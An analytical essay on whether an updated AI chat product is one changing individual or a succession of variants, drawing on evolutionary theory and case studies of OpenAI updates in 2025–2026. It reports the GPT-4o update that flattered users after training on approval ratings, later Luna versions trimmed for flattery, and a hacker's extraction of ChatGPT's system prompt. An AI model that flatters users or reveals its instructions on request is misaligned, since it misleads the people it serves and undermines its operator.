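# Updates under an unchanged name: is an AI product one changing individual or a succession of variants?

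## What changes when a chat assistant is updated, and two ways to count the change

An AI chat assistant is an online service that answers requests using a language model, a program trained on a very large body of text to continue a text. The best known are OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude, and Google's Gemini. The model runs on the provider's computers, so the provider can change it at any time, and users get the changed product from their next message on. Very often the product's name stays the same.

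On 28 May 2026, for example, OpenAI changed the writing style of GPT-5.5 Instant, one of the models inside ChatGPT, but kept the name. On the same day it announced that it would remove two older models, o3 and GPT-4.5, from ChatGPT over the summer because few people still used them. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* list both changes. In each case, something that people had been using went out of service and something else took over its work. Most readers will still describe the first as one thing changing and the second as two things disappearing, and these descriptions differ largely because OpenAI kept one name and dropped the others.

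The choice of description matters when asking whether AI products evolve by something like natural selection, with variants competing and some dropping out. The May update changed an existing individual if GPT-5.5 Instant is one individual, but it replaced one individual with another if each state of the product is an individual, and a history of selection consists of such replacements. Philosophers use the term individuation for the rule behind these choices, which determines what counts as one thing and when it is still the same thing.

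### The parts of a chat product

The core of the product is the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how it turns input into output. Providers first train the model at length on general text. In post-training, they train it further with examples and rewards to shape its behaviour, including its tone, its refusals and the length of its answers. Post-training produces a new set of weights, not a separate component in the running product. In October 2025 OpenAI retrained GPT-5 Instant to respond better to people in distress and released the new version under the same name.

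The provider can change everything other than the weights without training anything. For example, it can edit the system prompt, the written instructions it places before every conversation. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, the company periodically revises the prompt in its Claude apps, so some models have several dated prompts under one model name. These revisions do not apply to the API, through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. A model can therefore run under the same name with one set of instructions in the app and different instructions, or none, elsewhere.

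The provider can also change settings. One is the default amount of "thinking time" for models that work through a problem at length before they answer. Others, called sampling settings, control how the system draws each next word from the probabilities the model has calculated. Providers can add or remove tools, such as web search or a program that runs code. In the May update, GPT-5.5 Instant lost canvas, a separate workspace for writing and code. A router, software that decides which model answers a request, can send two people who picked the same option to different weights. From March 2026, paying users who reached their limit on GPT-5.4 Thinking got answers from the smaller GPT-5.4 mini until the limit lifted.

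The weights, system prompt, settings, tools and routing together make up the configuration. Users interact only with the configuration as a whole, so someone who notices that the answers have become shorter cannot tell which part changed, and the provider's announcement may not identify it. On 22 January 2026 OpenAI reported a change to the personality of GPT-5.2 Instant and identified it as a new system prompt. Nineteen days later it reported another change to the style of the same model, in much the same words, but did not say which part had changed.

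### Snapshots, aliases and the word "silent"

Businesses that build software on a model need it to stay the same, so providers use two kinds of names. A snapshot is a version that the provider promises to keep fixed. An alias is a name that points to whichever version the provider currently serves. The two can look alike. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* describes "claude-sonnet-4-6" as a fixed snapshot and "claude-sonnet-4-5" as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that model. Anthropic changed its naming scheme between the two generations, and it says people commonly mistake the newer names for aliases.

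OpenAI's alias "chat-latest" is designed to point to the model currently in use in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Changelog* lists updates to it on 24 June, 6 August, 7 October and 24 November 2026, which makes five models under one name within about five months. The rule for choosing the model also changed. In June the name pointed to the latest "Instant" model in ChatGPT, in August to the latest model for the Plus and Pro subscriptions, and from October to the latest for business customers as well. Elsewhere in its documentation OpenAI offers snapshots as a way to lock in one version, but the only snapshot listed in OpenAI's *Chat Latest* is the alias itself, so a developer who wants to keep using last month's model has no name to request it by.

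Even a snapshot does not fix everything that affects an assistant's behaviour. Anthropic promises not to update the weights or configuration behind an existing name, but says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen for harmful content) and the sampling logic can change, with minor effects on behaviour. The company evidently uses "configuration" in a narrower sense than the one above. Google is more guarded, saying only that its stable Gemini models "usually don't change".

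An in-place update changes a product in use but leaves its name alone. People often call such updates "silent", but a provider can keep the name and still announce the change. Google's "latest" aliases keep their names when the model behind them changes, and Google emails developers two weeks beforehand. GPT-6 Pro kept its name in October 2026 when OpenAI made it faster and let it split a task among several agents working in parallel, and OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* describe the change in detail.

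On 10 January 2026, OpenAI shortened the default thinking time of GPT-5.2 Thinking. It gave that date in an entry of 4 February, 25 days later. In the same change it also shortened the "Extended" setting by mistake, which it could hardly have announced. So an update can go unannounced because the provider chose to say nothing or because it did not know about the change. An announcement can also contain little information. The changelog entry for chat-latest on 24 November gives a date and a list of subscriptions but does not describe how the new model differs from the old one.

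Keeping a product's name through an update is relevant to counting individuals because the provider is proposing that the product is still the same thing. Announcing the update affects what users knew and could consent to, and what outsiders can now reconstruct, but not how many individuals there were.

### Transformational and variational change

The terms for the two descriptions come from evolutionary biology, chiefly from the geneticist Richard Lewontin. *The Organism as the Subject and Object of Evolution* (Levins and Lewontin, 1983) divides theories of historical change into two kinds. In transformational change, a group changes because its members do. The stars as a whole grow older because each star goes through the same stages, from birth through red giant and white dwarf to extinction. In variational change, the group changes because the proportions of different kinds of members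 shift, even if no member does. If long-necked giraffes leave more calves than short-necked ones, the average neck gets longer over many generations, though no giraffe's neck grows beyond its inherited length.

Giraffes also show why the distinction is easy to miss. On Lamarck's older theory, each giraffe stretched its neck toward the leaves and passed the gain on to its young, which would also make necks longer over the generations. Someone who knew only the average neck length in each century could not tell which process had produced the change. An observer who knows only the average behaviour of "ChatGPT" in each month is in a similar position.

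Only the distinction between change in a group's members and change in the proportions of different kinds of members carries over to software, and the question about AI products needs nothing more. Levins and Lewontin describe transformation as an unfolding in which internal forces drive a fixed sequence of stages, each preparing the next. An update to a chat assistant comes from outside, and the provider can reverse it, as OpenAI did when it put the Extended setting back. Their account of variation fits just as loosely, since mutations arise without regard to what the organism needs, whereas engineers produce new versions on purpose.

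Levins and Lewontin also hold that the evolution of living things is the only known variational process. That seems too strong, even for 1983. A trade changes this way when unprofitable shops close and profitable ones stay open, even if no shop changes how it does business. In principle, AI products could change this way too.

Variational change becomes evolution by natural selection under further conditions, which Lewontin had set out in 1970. Godfrey-Smith (2007), in *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, quotes them as perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory:

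1. Individuals in a population differ in their form, physiology or behaviour.
2. Those differences go with different rates of survival and reproduction.
3. Parents and offspring resemble each other in how much they contribute to future generations, so that fitness is heritable.

All three take it for granted that one can tell individuals apart. Variation needs at least two of them at a time. Survival needs a difference between an individual that has died and one that has changed past recognition, and heredity needs a parent and a child, as opposed to one thing early and late. With giraffes nobody has to stop and think about this, because each animal has its own skin, its own birth and its own death. (Biologists do have to stop and think about fungi and corals.)

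Suppose a provider retrains an assistant and replaces the old weights with the new ones overnight. If we count by name, there is one assistant throughout. It did not vary, die or have offspring, so none of Lewontin's conditions applies. If we count by version, there were two individuals with different traits. The first is gone, and the second resembles it because it began as a copy. This comes much closer to meeting Lewontin's conditions, but if the two versions were never in use at the same time, the population did not vary at any moment. Philosophers also disagree about whether lasting longer can count as being fitter where nothing reproduces.

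Counting by name still leaves some selection, because users can leave ChatGPT for Claude and a provider can close a product that nobody wants. But it excludes in-place updates from the evidence, leaving only competition between names, which is smaller in scale and slower. The same records can therefore show a lot of selection or very little, depending on how one chooses to count before looking at them.

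### What could count as the individual

There are at least five candidates, and an in-place update means something different under each.

| Candidate | It is the same individual as long as | An in-place update is |
|---|---|---|
| Name | the provider keeps the name | a change within one individual |
| Weights | the learned numbers stay the same | a new individual if the weights changed; otherwise a change in its surroundings |
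| Configuration | weights, system prompt, settings, tools and routing all stay the same | always a new individual |
| Version | the product stays in one recognisable state | a new individual, if the change is big enough to mark a new state |
| Lineage | each new version derives from an earlier one in the line | a further stage of one individual, unless the new version comes from elsewhere |

The name is the candidate that users and newspapers adopt by default, and anyone can check it. But names and models do not match one to one. When OpenAI released the GPT-5.6 family in July 2026, the names "gpt-5.6" and "gpt-5.6-sol" both led to the same model. OpenAI's *Models*, a catalogue page, describes Daybreak Blue as an alias for several general-purpose models with safeguards for security work. A conversation can also continue under a new name. When OpenAI removed the GPT-5.1 models from ChatGPT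 in March 2026, existing chats carried on with GPT-5.3 Instant or one of the GPT-5.4 models.

Weights are the closest thing software has to a genome, and they give a clear test of sameness, since two sets of weights are either identical or not. But the test often fails to reflect how much the assistant's behavior has changed. A few hours of further post-training would make a new individual even if no user could detect the difference, while a rewritten system prompt would not, even if it changed the assistant's whole manner. A provider also runs many copies of the same weights at once, so one has to say whether the individual is the set of weights or each running copy.

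Counting whole configurations removes the mismatch with behaviour but produces many individuals. If users can choose between several thinking levels and several personalities, one name covers many configurations at once, and this population varies all the time. Outsiders could not count the configurations, because providers publish only some of their parts. Under this rule, even Anthropic's fixed snapshots become new individuals whenever the company adjusts a safety classifier.

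Counting by version is a compromise. It follows the units that providers date and release, such as the five models released as chat-latest, and ignores the small adjustments in between. But someone has to decide which adjustments are small. On 25 September 2026, three days after launching GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, OpenAI fixed an image-encoding fault that had made both models worse at understanding pictures, and it advised developers who work with images to rerun their tests. The fix plausibly amounted to a new version for those developers, though it changed nothing for people who only typed text.

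A lineage, finally, is a line of versions, each derived from an earlier one. It comes closest to what people mean when they say that ChatGPT "has got better", but it is also the hardest candidate to trace. The catalogue describes GPT-5-Codex as "a version of GPT-5" adapted for programming, which is a claim about descent, but it lists o3 as "succeeded by GPT-5", which may mean only that GPT-5 replaced it. Lines can also branch, as GPT-5 did when the programming version appeared beside it, and they can merge. OpenAI presents GPT-5.3-Codex as its first model to combine the training methods of the Codex and GPT-5 lines. It is unusual for an individual to split and later rejoin, though grafted fruit trees are a similar case.

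### Four questions for each case

The candidate views give different counts of individuals, but they are compatible with the same account of events. Four questions identify the events that matter, and we can ask them of any update before choosing a way to count.

1. What changed: the weights, or something around them?
2. Were the old and the new state in use together, and for how long?
3. Who chose between which alternatives?
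4. What was derived from what?

The first question shows which candidates change at all, since a new system prompt makes a new configuration but leaves the weights as they were. The second bears on Lewontin's first condition. Providers usually release an update to some users before others, so old and new versions overlap for a few days, and a model that has left ChatGPT may still be sold through the API, as GPT-4o was after February 2026. It is worth recording whether an overlap took place among the public or inside a company's test programme.

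The third question concerns the second condition. Somebody or something has to determine which version stays, such as company staff comparing test results, users switching to another model, a router, or a cost calculation. The choice can be deliberate, as it is for the pigeon breeders Darwin discusses at the start of *On the Origin of Species*, but there must be alternatives. A company that builds one new version and installs it has selected among variants only if keeping the old version was a real option. The fourth question concerns heredity. If a provider trains the previous model further, the new one inherits most of its traits, whereas a model trained from scratch may inherit little besides the name.

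In June 2025 OpenAI put a new snapshot of its model o4-mini into service to improve the length of the answers. Less than a week later it returned to the earlier snapshot, because its automated monitoring had found a rise in content flags, the warnings that a text may break the rules. This clearly answers the third question, since OpenAI chose between two snapshots because of a measured difference in behaviour. OpenAI said almost nothing about the other questions. Its short notice does not mention whether the new snapshot had new weights, whether some users kept the old one during that week, or how one descended from the other. If we count by name, o4-mini changed and then changed back, but if we count by version, a new variant entered service and was withdrawn within days because it raised more content flags than the old one.

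## GPT-4o, April 2025: an update chosen by testing and then withdrawn

About six weeks before it pulled the o4-mini snapshot, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and it explained this withdrawal at length. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the episode and how the company usually makes updates. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) covered the same events in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* for the New York Times, which interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The two accounts mostly agree on what happened but differ on what the company knew when it launched the update.

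### How OpenAI makes an update

An update starts as many small changes to the way OpenAI trains the model, such as fresher data or a new source of feedback. Engineers test these separately and then combine them in one model, which needs new post-training. The model first learns from a broad set of good answers by people or other models. In the reinforcement learning that follows, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. How much each signal counts shapes the finished model's behaviour.

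The candidate model then has to pass several checks. In offline evaluations, it answers stored test questions in maths, coding and general chat. Experienced staff also spend hours talking to it, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Safety tests can block a launch, but in April 2025 the blocking tests mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. Finally, OpenAI runs a small A/B test, in which some users get the new version while the rest keep the old one. It compares thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between answers shown side by side, and patterns of use.

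The company describes one combined model going through these checks. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, engineers made many versions of GPT-4o for the April update, each with a slightly different recipe. They kept the handful that scored highest on intelligence and safety and tested those with users. Both accounts can be true if engineers combined the small changes in several ways, but only the newspaper describes a choice among whole models.

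Other companies work in much the same way. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta took the model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger through 15 versions, eight of them after the public launch. In week-long A/B tests, seven of those eight increased users' engagement compared with the baseline. Microsoft's *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes a similar mix of offline tests, staff use and A/B experiments, and warns that offline results do not perfectly predict results with users.

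### From launch to rollback

OpenAI had by then released five major updates to GPT-4o without changing its name. Its release notes date updates to August, September and November 2024 and to January and March 2025, which would make April's the sixth. The August 2024 update had been running for about a week before the company mentioned it. Digital Trends' *There’s something strange about the latest update to ChatGPT* (2024) reported that OpenAI then said users tended to prefer the new version, without saying exactly how its answers differed.

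OpenAI did not announce the April update in advance either, because it expected the change to be subtle. In a short release note dated 25 April, it listed better problem-solving, changes to when the model saves memories about a user, and a more "proactive" manner, but not a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI considers such ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people sometimes rate an answer highly because it agrees with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the new signal and the other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and agree with them regardless of the merits. Each change had looked beneficial when engineers tested it alone.

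Offline evaluations generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred the answers of this version, known internally as HH, and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI says that some expert testers who checked it by hand felt its behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy. Three employees told the newspaper that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had opened a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If they are right, the company chose HH knowing about the trait that later led it to withdraw the update. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and gave the favourable numbers more weight than the testers' doubts.

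The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon began posting examples of flattery. VentureBeat (2025) describes one in which ChatGPT called a joke plan to sell "shit on a stick" genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it started returning to the previous version of GPT-4o, which took about 24 hours.

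The prompt change confused people about the cause, which lay in the model's weights. For a day or two, even an OpenAI employee, Aidan McLaughlin, publicly blamed the system message. He posted that the company had launched with one that had unintended effects and had now found "an antidote". According to Fortune (2025), a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator said he had tricked ChatGPT into revealing its instructions from before and after the change. The old ones told the model to match the user's tone and "vibe". The programmer Simon Willison (2025) published the comparison, in which the new prompt told the model to avoid "sycophantic flattery", and at first he thought the old wording was the cause. He later added that OpenAI had ruled this out and that other observers said the phrase had been there for much longer. Mikhail Parakhin, a former Microsoft executive cited in The Decoder's *OpenAI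 rolls back ChatGPT model update after complaints about tone* (2025), pointed out that prompting cannot simply switch off a tendency that a model has acquired in training.

### Where something was selected

The April update changed the weights, the emergency fix changed the prompt, and the rollback changed the weights again. The old and new weights were in use together during at least the A/B test, the two-day rollout and the rollback. Fortune reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said on Tuesday 29 April that free users were already back on the earlier version and that he hoped paying users would follow later that day. For a few hours, then, two people asking "GPT-4o" the same question could get answers from different models depending on whether they paid.

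The clearest selection took place before launch, when several candidates with different traits existed at once and those differences determined which one went into service. If we count only public products, most of the candidates never belonged to the population, and if we count by name, none did. But even if we ignore the rejected candidates, OpenAI still chose between HH and the version already in use. It describes asking itself whether to withhold the update, so it could have kept the old version.

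OpenAI decided which version each user in the A/B test got, so users did not choose between versions as shoppers choose between brands. They supplied ratings, comparisons and return visits, and the company decided how much these should count. Ratings from ChatGPT users had also helped to train HH, and ratings were then among the measures by which it did well in the test. A test that relies on users' approval is poorly suited to catching a model that has learned to seek approval, and OpenAI concedes that its A/B tests lacked the right signals. Meta was more cautious in training its social characters. Nie and colleagues relied mainly on the preferences of trained annotators, because they found signals from ordinary users noisy, and they filtered out comparisons in which the answers differed too much in length or number of emoji. But their goal was still engagement, so their tests would not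 necessarily have penalised flattery either.

Reinforcement learning also resembles selection, since it makes some kinds of answer more common and others rarer. Training is therefore variational for the answers but transformational for the model itself, which changes by having its weights adjusted. The selection that matters for the product's history is between finished models.

Public complaints influenced OpenAI's decision, but it is harder to say that the public selected anything. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that OpenAI's most vocal users hated HH, but many others may have liked it. VentureBeat reported that Joanne Jang, who led OpenAI's work on model behaviour, acknowledged after the rollback that some people had enjoyed the recent GPT-4o's outgoing, emoji-heavy personality. Neither OpenAI nor the newspaper gives figures for people leaving ChatGPT that weekend, and in testing HH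 had made people come back more often. If daily use alone had decided the matter, HH would probably have stayed. OpenAI made the decision to withdraw it after reading complaints and its own early data.

If users' preferences were steadily pushing the market towards flattering models, newer models should flatter more than older ones. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) compared models by release date and found all of them sycophantic on average, but the upward trend since 2024 was small and statistically insignificant (p = 0.136). This counts against a strong market-wide pull towards flattery, though there could still be a weaker one that companies keep correcting, as OpenAI did in April 2025.

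When OpenAI rolled back, it restored the version from late March, known inside the company as GG. Altman had complained that "the last couple of" updates made the model too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company kept GG because going back further would have lost its gains in maths, science and coding. GG's flattery came with those gains, though OpenAI didn't want it. Biologists call a similar effect hitchhiking, in which a gene spreads because it sits close to a useful one on the chromosome.

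It is unclear which model HH descended from. OpenAI says that in post-training it starts from a "pre-trained base model". If it went back to such a model for every update, GG and HH were siblings that shared most of a training recipe. If it trained GG further, HH was GG's child. Either history would explain why the versions resemble each other, which is enough for heredity in a loose sense, but the family trees would differ. Parentage is clear for Copilot, because *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* describes how Microsoft continued reinforcement learning from the saved weights of its previous model.

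### What a rollback restores

OpenAI could have reduced the flattery by retraining HH, giving it stricter instructions, or putting older weights back into service. It used stricter instructions for about a day and then restored older weights. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also promised better training in the future. If the three methods had worked equally well, users could not have told them apart, because they would have seen only that GPT-4o flattered them less than before.

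Counted by name, all three are the same event, in which one product picked up a bad habit and lost it. *M-CARE* (2026), a collection of AI behaviour problems written up like medical case reports, treats the episode this way. The patient is GPT-4o as ChatGPT's users met it, and its condition is "iatrogenic", meaning caused by treatment. According to *M-CARE*, GPT-4o was not pathologically sycophantic before the update, which is hard to reconcile with Altman's remark about the last couple of updates. The medical framing also suggests a recovery, but HH's weights were as prone to flattery when they were withdrawn as when they were released.

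If we identify a version by its weights, GG went out of service for a few days and came back as the same individual. OpenAI had kept a copy of GG, and it may well have kept one of HH, so a version that no longer answers anyone is closer to a seed in storage than to a dead giraffe. A rollback therefore makes it hard to define survival as the continued existence of the weights, since almost nothing a company stores would then ever die. A better measure is the share of conversations that each version handles. HH went from a small test group to all of ChatGPT's GPT-4o traffic and then to none within about a week of its launch, while GG's share went the opposite way.

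Counting by configuration gives a third answer. Fortune reports that Pliny compared the problematic prompt with GPT-4o's prompt after the rollback. If the new instructions stayed in place when the old weights returned, the result was a new combination, and the configuration from before 24 April did not return. OpenAI changed GPT-4o's instructions again on 12 May to make it call the image generator more reliably. Someone who counts by version would probably ignore these differences and say that GG returned with a slightly different prompt.

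If we count by lineage, HH's place depends on whether later versions of GPT-4o derived anything from it. If they did not, HH was a short side branch that ended in April. If OpenAI reused part of HH's training, some of HH survived in later versions even though the rollback took it out of service. OpenAI said that it was testing new fixes but did not say which weights it was testing them on.

The case for counting by name is stronger than it looks from the weights alone. People's accounts and past conversations carried on throughout. The April update had changed when GPT-4o saves memories, and whatever HH saved that weekend presumably remained available to GG afterwards. The restored model may therefore have been using memories saved by the withdrawn one, in which case the product did not fully return to its earlier state. A person who had confided in ChatGPT on Saturday and returned on Wednesday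 had good practical reasons to regard it as the same assistant. But counting by name does not explain why the flattery decreased, which happened because the company replaced the flattering model instead of correcting it.

Public complaints played a large part in the withdrawal of the GPT-4o update, whereas automated monitoring led to the withdrawal of the o4-mini snapshot. The content flags had nothing obvious to do with the trait OpenAI had been trying to improve. In *OpenAI is rolling back an o4-mini snapshot*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user wrote that the faulty snapshot might explain why the system had kept flagging a request to rewrite a text the model had produced. The user had given up on that conversation. After the April episode, OpenAI had promised to communicate even subtle updates proactively. Yet its model release notes have no entry for the launch of the o4-mini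 snapshot a month later, only one for its withdrawal, so they would not have shown that o4-mini had changed if the monitoring had found nothing.

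## GPT-5.6 and GPT-6 Luna, 2026: different models under one name

When OpenAI rolled back GPT-4o, free users got the old version a few hours before paying users did, so the name briefly covered two models. In August 2026 the company made such a split an ongoing arrangement. It had released GPT-5.6 Sol and the smaller GPT-5.6 Luna in July, and on 6 August it put new versions of both into Chat, the part of ChatGPT for ordinary conversation. The July versions stayed in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, and in ChatGPT Work, which carries out longer tasks such as preparing documents.

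### The July and August versions of GPT-5.6

OpenAI publishes system cards, which report how its models do in safety and capability tests. The card for this release, *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (2026), adds "July" or "August" to the names because "GPT-5.6 Sol" alone no longer identified one model. OpenAI writes that the new versions "are distinct from, and do not replace" the earlier ones. According to the card, they replaced GPT-5.5 Instant, a model with a different name.

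This is right for Codex and Work but not quite right for Chat. Paying users had been getting GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT since July, and OpenAI's announcement for users, *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), described the change as "updating GPT‑5.6 Sol in Chat". So the August Sol replaced a model with another name and, in Chat, an earlier model also called GPT‑5.6 Sol, which kept running in Codex and Work.

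The name "Sol" now covered two models instead of one because OpenAI had tuned the new Sol for everyday chats, with shorter answers, less formatting and fewer factual mistakes. But in the same release, OpenAI reduced the number of models a Plus subscriber saw in Chat. One model now gave both quick answers and slow, reasoned ones, and OpenAI wanted users to stop feeling that they were switching models when they chose higher effort. So a subscriber who only used Chat had reason to think one model had replaced two.

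OpenAI reported the July and August versions of Sol side by side on two biology tests. In the first, the model gets five candidate proteins designed to attach to the same spot on a target and has to find the one that does. The July version scored 7.6% and the August version 5.27%. The second test compares the model's DNA designs with those of a freely available design program, and the scores were 13.7% and 12.55%. All four scores are far below the levels that would worry OpenAI (30% and 90%). The card gives no margins of error, so the scores are weak evidence that the August version is worse at biology.

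Elsewhere in the card, OpenAI relied on the July version's results instead of testing the August version. It did not run its AI self-improvement tests on the August Sol because the model had "similar capabilities" to the July release on several other evaluations. It also skipped a third biology test, whose result could no longer change the overall verdict, and referred readers to the July version's score. This is reasonable if the two versions share most of their training, but OpenAI does not say in the card what the August version was derived from.

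### Three versions of GPT-6 Luna

OpenAI did the same with the next generation. On 22 September 2026 it introduced GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in Work and Codex, and told users that these were "separate from the models available in Chat". On 7 October it brought GPT-6 to Chat, with Sol for paying users and, from the next day, Luna for Free and Go users. It again left the models in Work and Codex unchanged.

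The Chat versions had their own card, in which OpenAI compared them with the September versions of the same two models, according to 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), an article on a Chinese financial news site. The October versions did slightly worse at resisting attackers who keep rewording a forbidden request, though the confidence intervals mostly overlapped. They also gave much longer answers. On a set of questions from clinicians' work, Luna's average answer grew from 2,920 characters in GPT-5.6 to 5,289.

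Three weeks later OpenAI changed Luna again. Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* reports that OpenAI promised more concise answers and less excessive flattery in its release notes of 29 October. The change applied to Free, Go and logged-out users. Plus and Pro subscribers got the new version only as a fallback model after using up their GPT-6 messages.

*Deployment safety*, OpenAI's index of its system cards, lists an addendum for this version dated October 29, 2026. The day is needed to tell the two Chat versions of Luna apart, since both came out in October. The Argentine news site Infobae (2026) reported the addendum's figures, which appear below beside those OpenAI published in August for GPT-5.6 Luna. HealthBench is OpenAI's set of health questions, and higher scores are better.

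| Measure | GPT-5.6 Luna (August) | GPT-6 Luna (7 October) | GPT-6 Luna (29 October) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 53.3 | 50.4 | 48.2 |
| HealthBench Hard | 28.7 | 27.2 | 22.8 |
| HealthBench Consensus | 94.8 | 95.0 | 93.3 |
| HealthBench Professional | 44.1 | 48.2 | 47.4 |
| MentalHealthBench | not reported | 51.73 | 48.68 |
| Average answer length (characters) | 1,567 | 3,361 | 2,970 |

The August column comes from a different card, and OpenAI warns that scores from different cards are generally not directly comparable. With that caution, the 29 October version's answers were about 12% shorter than its predecessor's but still almost twice as long as GPT-5.6 Luna's.

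The drop in the main HealthBench score is probably larger than it looks, because OpenAI adjusts the score for length. The rule in the August card deducts 2.99 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000. If OpenAI used the same rule in October, it deducted about 8.1 points from the 7 October version and about 5.8 from the 29 October version. The scores before adjustment would be roughly 58.5 and 54.0, a fall of 4.5 points instead of 2.2. Infobae gives a standard error of about 0.97 for the new version's MentalHealthBench score. If the old score was about as uncertain, the three-point fall on that benchmark is a little over two standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance alone.

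The new version also made more factual errors than the 7 October one on all six of OpenAI's measures, though fewer than GPT-5.6 Luna. OpenAI showed these rates only in a chart, so Infobae could report the direction of the change but not its size. According to press descriptions, the release note presented the update as a change in length and tone. The loss of accuracy is in the addendum, so someone who read only the note would have learned about the changes they were most likely to notice anyway, but not about the additional errors.

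According to GeekWeek's *Najmądrzejsza wersja ChatGPT już jest. OpenAI każe za to płacić*, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol for professional users and developers, and a week later a version for everyday chat called simply GPT-6.2. In its safety statement, OpenAI identified this last model by date, as the version of 23 November.

### What OpenAI told users, October 2025 to October 2026

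The table lists the times OpenAI put a new version into use under an existing name. It leaves out changes that the company attributed to the system prompt, thinking time or a fault in image handling.

| Date | Name | What OpenAI told users |
|---|---|---|
| 3 October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant | Recognises distress better, calms conversations down and points people to crisis services |
| 10 February 2026 | GPT-5.2 Instant | More measured tone, with the most important information first |
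| 16 March 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant | Better tone in follow-ups, fewer teasers such as "You'll never believe…" |
| 28 May 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | Easier to read, more natural, fewer long or bullet-heavy answers |
| 24 June 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant | An entry in the ChatGPT release notes, but none in the *Model Release Notes* |
| 6 August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna | More focused answers, fewer mistakes, a slider for effort; no change to the Sol in Work and Codex |
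| 7 October 2026 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Interactive answers that begin before the model has finished thinking; no change in Work and Codex |
| 16 October 2026 | GPT-6 Pro | Faster, better with tools, several agents working in parallel |
| 29 October 2026 | GPT-6 Luna | More concise answers, less flattery |

That makes nine occasions in under 13 months, and on most of them OpenAI described a change of manner. It published figures later or in a different document. Those for the update of 3 October 2025 appeared 24 days afterwards in *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025), where OpenAI wrote that it had worked with more than 170 mental health experts and had cut responses that fell short of its standard by 65 to 80%.

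The record is also spread over several lists. The *Model Release Notes* have no entry for the GPT-5.5 Instant update of June or for the new GPT-5.6 versions of August. Someone who relied on them would conclude that GPT-5.5 Instant had two states, while the August card has separate columns for three. The word "update" also doesn't reliably distinguish a new name from a change to an existing model. OpenAI used the heading "GPT-5.3 Instant Update" on 3 March 2026 for the first entry under a new name, and almost the same heading 13 days later for a change to that model.

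### The argument from coexistence

One thing can have different properties at different times. We count a poker that is hot in the fire and cold an hour later as one poker. Someone who counts AI products by name can treat most rows in the table the same way. For example, GPT-5.3 Instant wrote teasers in early March and fewer of them later that month.

This description fails when the differing properties exist at the same time. On 7 August 2026, the Sol in Chat had been through OpenAI's training for everyday conversation and the Sol in Codex had not. A single model cannot both have had and not have had that training on the same day, so the name "GPT-5.6 Sol" covered two models. This follows from what is often called Leibniz's law, which says that if A and B are the same thing, whatever is true of A is true of B. The argument relies only on the fact that OpenAI altered one Sol and not the other,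 so it holds even if the biology scores differed by chance.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) introduced Sol, Luna and the mid-priced Terra in July. By the same reasoning, these three names covered at least five models, counting the August versions of Sol and Luna.

The argument does not show that every update creates a new individual. The two October versions of Luna served the same users one after the other, and probably overlapped only while OpenAI was rolling out the second. One could accept the argument and still hold that Luna in Chat was one individual, which changed on 29 October, and that Luna in Codex was another. Counting individuals by place of use is consistent with Leibniz's law and fits the experience of people who open the same app every day. But it makes the number of individuals depend on how OpenAI divides up its apps, and OpenAI can change that without changing any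 model.

A defender of the name can also reply that one product may have several models as parts. A river is fast in the mountains and slow near the sea, but it is still one river because the speeds belong to different stretches of it. Likewise, "GPT-5.6 Sol" could be one product with a July part and an August part. OpenAI's announcement fits this reading, since it mentions "the version of GPT‑5.6 Sol that powers Work and Codex", as if there were one Sol with several versions. The company also put both versions in the same risk categories.

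I think the reply shows that the product can be one thing, but there are still two models under it, which is all that the argument from coexistence claims. The reply also doesn't explain what holds the parts together. A router and the models behind it depend on each other, because the router is useless without models to send requests to. The July and August versions of Sol don't depend on each other, since OpenAI could withdraw either one and the other would work as before. They share a name, a provider and probably most of their ancestry, but so do dogs of one breed, which we would normally call a population.

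On that reading, Lewontin's first condition is met, because variants with different traits were available to ordinary users at the same time, not only in company tests. Competition between them was limited, however. OpenAI offered the August Sol only in Chat, so its success there took no conversations away from the July Sol in Codex. In Chat, the August version replaced both GPT-5.5 Instant and the July Sol.

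### What a published score refers to

If one name covers several models, a score published under that name may belong to any of them. In the August card, OpenAI says that its comparison values for older models come from the "latest versions" of those models and may therefore differ slightly from the values published at launch. A figure for GPT-5.3 Instant in that card should therefore describe the model as it was after the March update. If an older document gives a different figure, a reader cannot tell how much of the difference comes from the model, because some of it may come from OpenAI's changes to its policies, graders and question sets, or from variation between runs.

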